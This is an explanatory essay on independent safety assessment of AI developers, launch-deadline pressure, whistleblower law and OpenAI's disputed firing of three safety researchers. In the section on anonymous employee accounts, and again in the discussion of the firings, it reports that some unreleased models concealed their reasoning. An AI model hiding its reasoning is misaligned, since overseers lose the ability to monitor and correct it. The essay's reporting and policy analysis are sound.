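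According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of an incident requires being able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. This access would help explain why the models behaved as they did. To explain why people kept testing them, an investigator would also need the warnings staff received and the reasons managers gave for continuing. Wijk and colleagues were studying the agents' behaviour, so their report could not settle whether schedule pressure contributed to the decision to restart the tests on 8 July.

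### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the work

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Donors fund it, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It has also criticised companies that gave it access. In May, METR (2026) found that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access that autumn.

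Still, METR needs access that only the companies can give, and it has admitted that this affected some of its choices. Money can create a similar dependence before any contract exists. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned the idea down because it thought it could do more good independently. That is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor that might sell itself to the company it is assessing has a reason to stay friendly.

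The best evidence on who should pay assessors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A safety review is also much harder to repeat than a pollution measurement.

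A shared fund would be difficult to set up for AI, since few organisations can do the work and most have already worked with the developers. It would be easier for each company to change who hires its assessor, and it could do that now. American law makes a board committee at each listed company responsible for hiring the financial auditor, and restricts the consulting that the auditor can sell to the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could likewise choose the assessor and approve its fee, so that the executives who set launch dates no longer hire the people who check them.

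The power to end the contract may matter even more, because an assessor that fears dismissal may soften its findings. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's description. A similar clause in an assessor's contract would require nothing of a developer unless it dismissed the assessor, and it would have ruled out an unannounced exit from METR's spring project.

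The White House accord of 29 September leaves open who would pay outside assessors, how much access they would have and to whom they would report. CNBC reports that President Trump encouraged companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which lets them choose either. An auditor normally checks conduct against a standard, whereas an evaluator may study whatever question it and the company agree on. OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so a company could apparently satisfy the accord without letting anyone examine a launch decision. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but until then a developer can mostly choose which questions an outsider may ask.

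### An assessment of one launch

A check on launch pressure could be much smaller than any of these projects. The assessor would need the original test plan, the logs, the decision record and the approvers' messages from the last two weeks, and would interview perhaps ten people it had chosen itself. Most of this work requires no expertise in AI, so an organisation that investigates accidents or audits hospitals could do it with one technical adviser.

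It would also be easier to publish. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might have helped rivals build better models. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that a test ended four days early. The whole public statement for Larch 4 might read as follows.

> Staff completed every planned test except five days of attacks on the safeguards. Testing began late, and there was no time for the attacks before the launch date. The company's published record is accurate on both points. We chose the nine people we interviewed, and seven agreed that the deadline was the reason. The company declined to show us messages from before 1 May.

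## What employees may tell outsiders

No assessor has yet published a statement like the one for Larch 4. Most of what outsiders know about launch pressure comes from employees who talked to reporters. They revealed how briefly OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and o3, and they described the emails about monitoring.

Employeees' public accounts are selective. Someone who thinks the schedule was reasonable has little reason to call a journalist, so alarming accounts are more likely to come out. But employees who talk risk their jobs and sometimes very valuable shares, so many worried people say nothing, and their silence doesn't show that a review went well.

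Anonymity makes the evidence even harder to weigh. In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers, and that employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. The article did not name those employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story, but readers can't tell how many had seen the tests themselves. A signed petition is better evidence of how common a worry is, though it can't show whether anyone cut a particular test short. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, said she and 1,385 others had signed one asking the US government to slow AI development. She guessed this was 8–10% of the staff of frontier developers, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires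 Three Safety Researchers*.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm a specific claim. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described one case in a letter to Sam Altman. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Microsoft could check the claim because it involved a particular product, country and missing approval, while a claim that people felt rushed is much harder to settle.

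### Four ways to raise a concern

A tester who thinks a deadline has spoiled a safety review can complain inside the company, report it to an authority, talk to an outside researcher or go to the press. American law treats these disclosures differently, mostly depending on who receives the information.

| Route | What an employee may reveal | Legal protection | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
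| Complaint inside the company | Anything the recipient is allowed to see | Good for reports of lawbreaking, narrower for dangers that break no law | Usually nothing |
| Report to an authority | Confidential facts that bear on the report | Similar to an internal complaint, with extra protection for trade secrets | Little, unless the authority acts |
| Conversation with an outside researcher | Opinions, public facts and whatever the company has approved | Little | Whatever the researcher may publish |
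| Leak to the press | Opinions and public facts, since revealing confidential ones usually breaks a contract | Little, except for complaints about working conditions | What the source and the reporter choose |

A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

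Launch pressure is partly a matter of working conditions, so staff may have more freedom to discuss it than they realise. Federal labour law lets most employees who aren't supervisors join together to complain about their conditions, sometimes to reporters. In California, employers also can't forbid staff to disclose working conditions, though the law doesn't let staff reveal trade secrets. A tester could arguably tell a journalist that her team had worked three weekends in a row to meet a launch date, but she could not describe the attack that got past the model's safeguards. It is unclear how a court would treat a disclosure that testing ended five days early.

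### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

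Such a promise is called a non-disparagement agreement. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, which protects particular facts, it forbids criticism even when the criticism uses only public information. OpenAI's terms also forbade people to mention that the agreement existed, so outsiders could not know that a former employee had a financial reason to keep quiet.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Verge Today reported that six of them stayed anonymous. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, provide an anonymous way to report concerns, let staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate. Their boldest request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

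The signatories gave few specific facts, which Platformer questioned in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They gave so few partly because the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about still applied to them. Someone who obeys such an agreement can give only a vague warning, which is easy to dismiss. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers the signatories feared did not involve breaking the law.

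A month later, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Under federal rules, companies may not stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the commission.

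### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects some employee reports of danger even if no law has been broken. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a covered employee for reporting activities that the employee has reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violate SB 53. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. SB 53 doesn't list reporters or outside researchers as recipients. It also doesn't define "federal authority", so a letter to a single member of Congress might not count.

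When employees report catastrophic risks, SB 53 explicitly protects only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. A salesperson who saw a worrying test result would probably not qualify, nor would an outside contractor. But an older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is illegal, so it could still protect the salesperson for reporting a breach of SB 53.

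A developer's wording therefore affects what its staff can safely report. When Marlow, the strict firm in the earlier example, stops its attacks a day early, any employee can report the breach of SB 53. Fenwick, the vague firm, has broken no promise, so its tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the skipped work had created a catastrophic risk. That is very hard to show before anything has gone wrong.

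Large developers must also let covered staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. To do so, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that a report does not have to go to an officer or director it accuses. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small team, because if four people ran a test, their manager can probably guess who complained about it.

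An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A successful employee can also recover legal fees. These terms matter because employers seldom record that they dismissed someone for complaining.

The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, go further in protecting people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. These rules may do little for someone employed in San Francisco.

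### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. As introduced, the bill would also let them report to members of Congress.

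In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it has only until 3 January to pass.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026 (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack.

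The fullest account is the Wall Street Journal's, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI investigators looking for the source of the leak asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had reported on the attack. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

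| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
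| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked to lose that access nearly a year earlier, and reported it when she opened a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

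Both sides could be telling the truth, since an employee can break a rule about messaging apps without revealing a secret. But OpenAI has mostly explained what was not the reason, or not the only one. It may have good legal reasons not to publish the details of somebody's misconduct, but those would not stop it from giving the details to the researchers themselves, which Balesni has publicly invited it to do. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice, but they make the dispute harder to resolve because the erased texts might have cleared him.

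OpenAI has dismissed safety critics in disputed circumstances. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 commentary, reports his claim that the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about security. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she calls "absolutely false".

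These cases are a good reason to ask questions, but they don't prove a pattern, because employees who criticise the company and keep their jobs rarely make the news. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals may frighten other employees. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the risk of letting companies supervise themselves. None of this evidence is neutral, because Koch helps AI whistleblowers and the researchers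 have their own reputations to defend. But it is plausible that the firings frighten staff, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

SB 53 might give the dismissed researchers only limited help. The law does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, however serious the subject. But Balesni had also taken his worries about models with hidden reasoning to a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Those complaints might be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk and the researchers could show that the complaints contributed to their dismissals.

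In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic has published such a rule for METR. Its staff should share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). Employees can check the list before speaking. A complete rule would also name the approved messaging apps, since part of the dispute at OpenAI was about Signal.

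### The letter from twenty House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions about the dismissals and OpenAI's security incidents, with answers due on 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly by late November, though it may have answered in private.

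The lawmakers wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. OpenAI could hardly answer in public if the information was secret. It could more easily say which written rule each broke and when staff first received that rule. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. OpenAI could simply answer no, since it denies having fired even these three for that.

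They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring. A developer's directors may see such complaints through the internal channel, but outsiders usually learn of them only from leaks.

### What to ask a company about its staff

Companies have good reasons to keep model designs and unfixed flaws confidential. If managers expect leaks, they may also share less inside the company, so fewer employees can notice a problem. A promise never to dismiss anyone who shares "safety information" would therefore be too broad, because it could protect someone who posted a working attack online.

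Most facts about launch pressure don't reveal designs or security flaws. A developer could keep its limits on disclosing those and still let staff tell an approved assessor about any test date, deadline or rejected objection, without asking permission or informing a manager.

Outsiders can reasonably ask a developer to publish its whole reporting policy. The policy should say which employees, former employees and contractors may use each channel, who investigates a complaint about the chief executive, what staff may tell assessors and legislators, and when the company may ask to search a personal phone. Publishing it would take little work, since the company needs such rules anyway.

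Outsiders can also ask developers for yearly figures on the concerns staff raised about safety tests and launches. A developer might report that employees raised 46 concerns, and that managers changed something in response to 14, rejected 21 with written reasons, and had yet to answer 11. Yearly totals are less likely than figures for one launch to reveal who complained.

A high number of internal reports is not necessarily a bad sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American companies whose staff made more use of internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the study does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits or reduced fines. But a developer with thousands of employees and no complaints about a rushed launch probably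 has a reporting channel that people don't trust. If OpenAI published its totals for the months before and after October, outsiders could begin to test whether the dismissals had silenced people.

Outsiders should ask how the company would show that it had kept a promise not to retaliate, since such a promise is easy to make. The company could promise written reasons to anyone it dismisses within a year of raising a safety concern, and have a lawyer chosen by the board check the evidence. It could also publish the number of such dismissals. Suppose a company dismisses 1% of its staff annually, and two of the 40 employees who raised concerns were dismissed within a year. Chance alone would produce two or more dismissals about 6% of the time. That would justify asking the lawyer to look at both cases again, though it would not prove retaliation.
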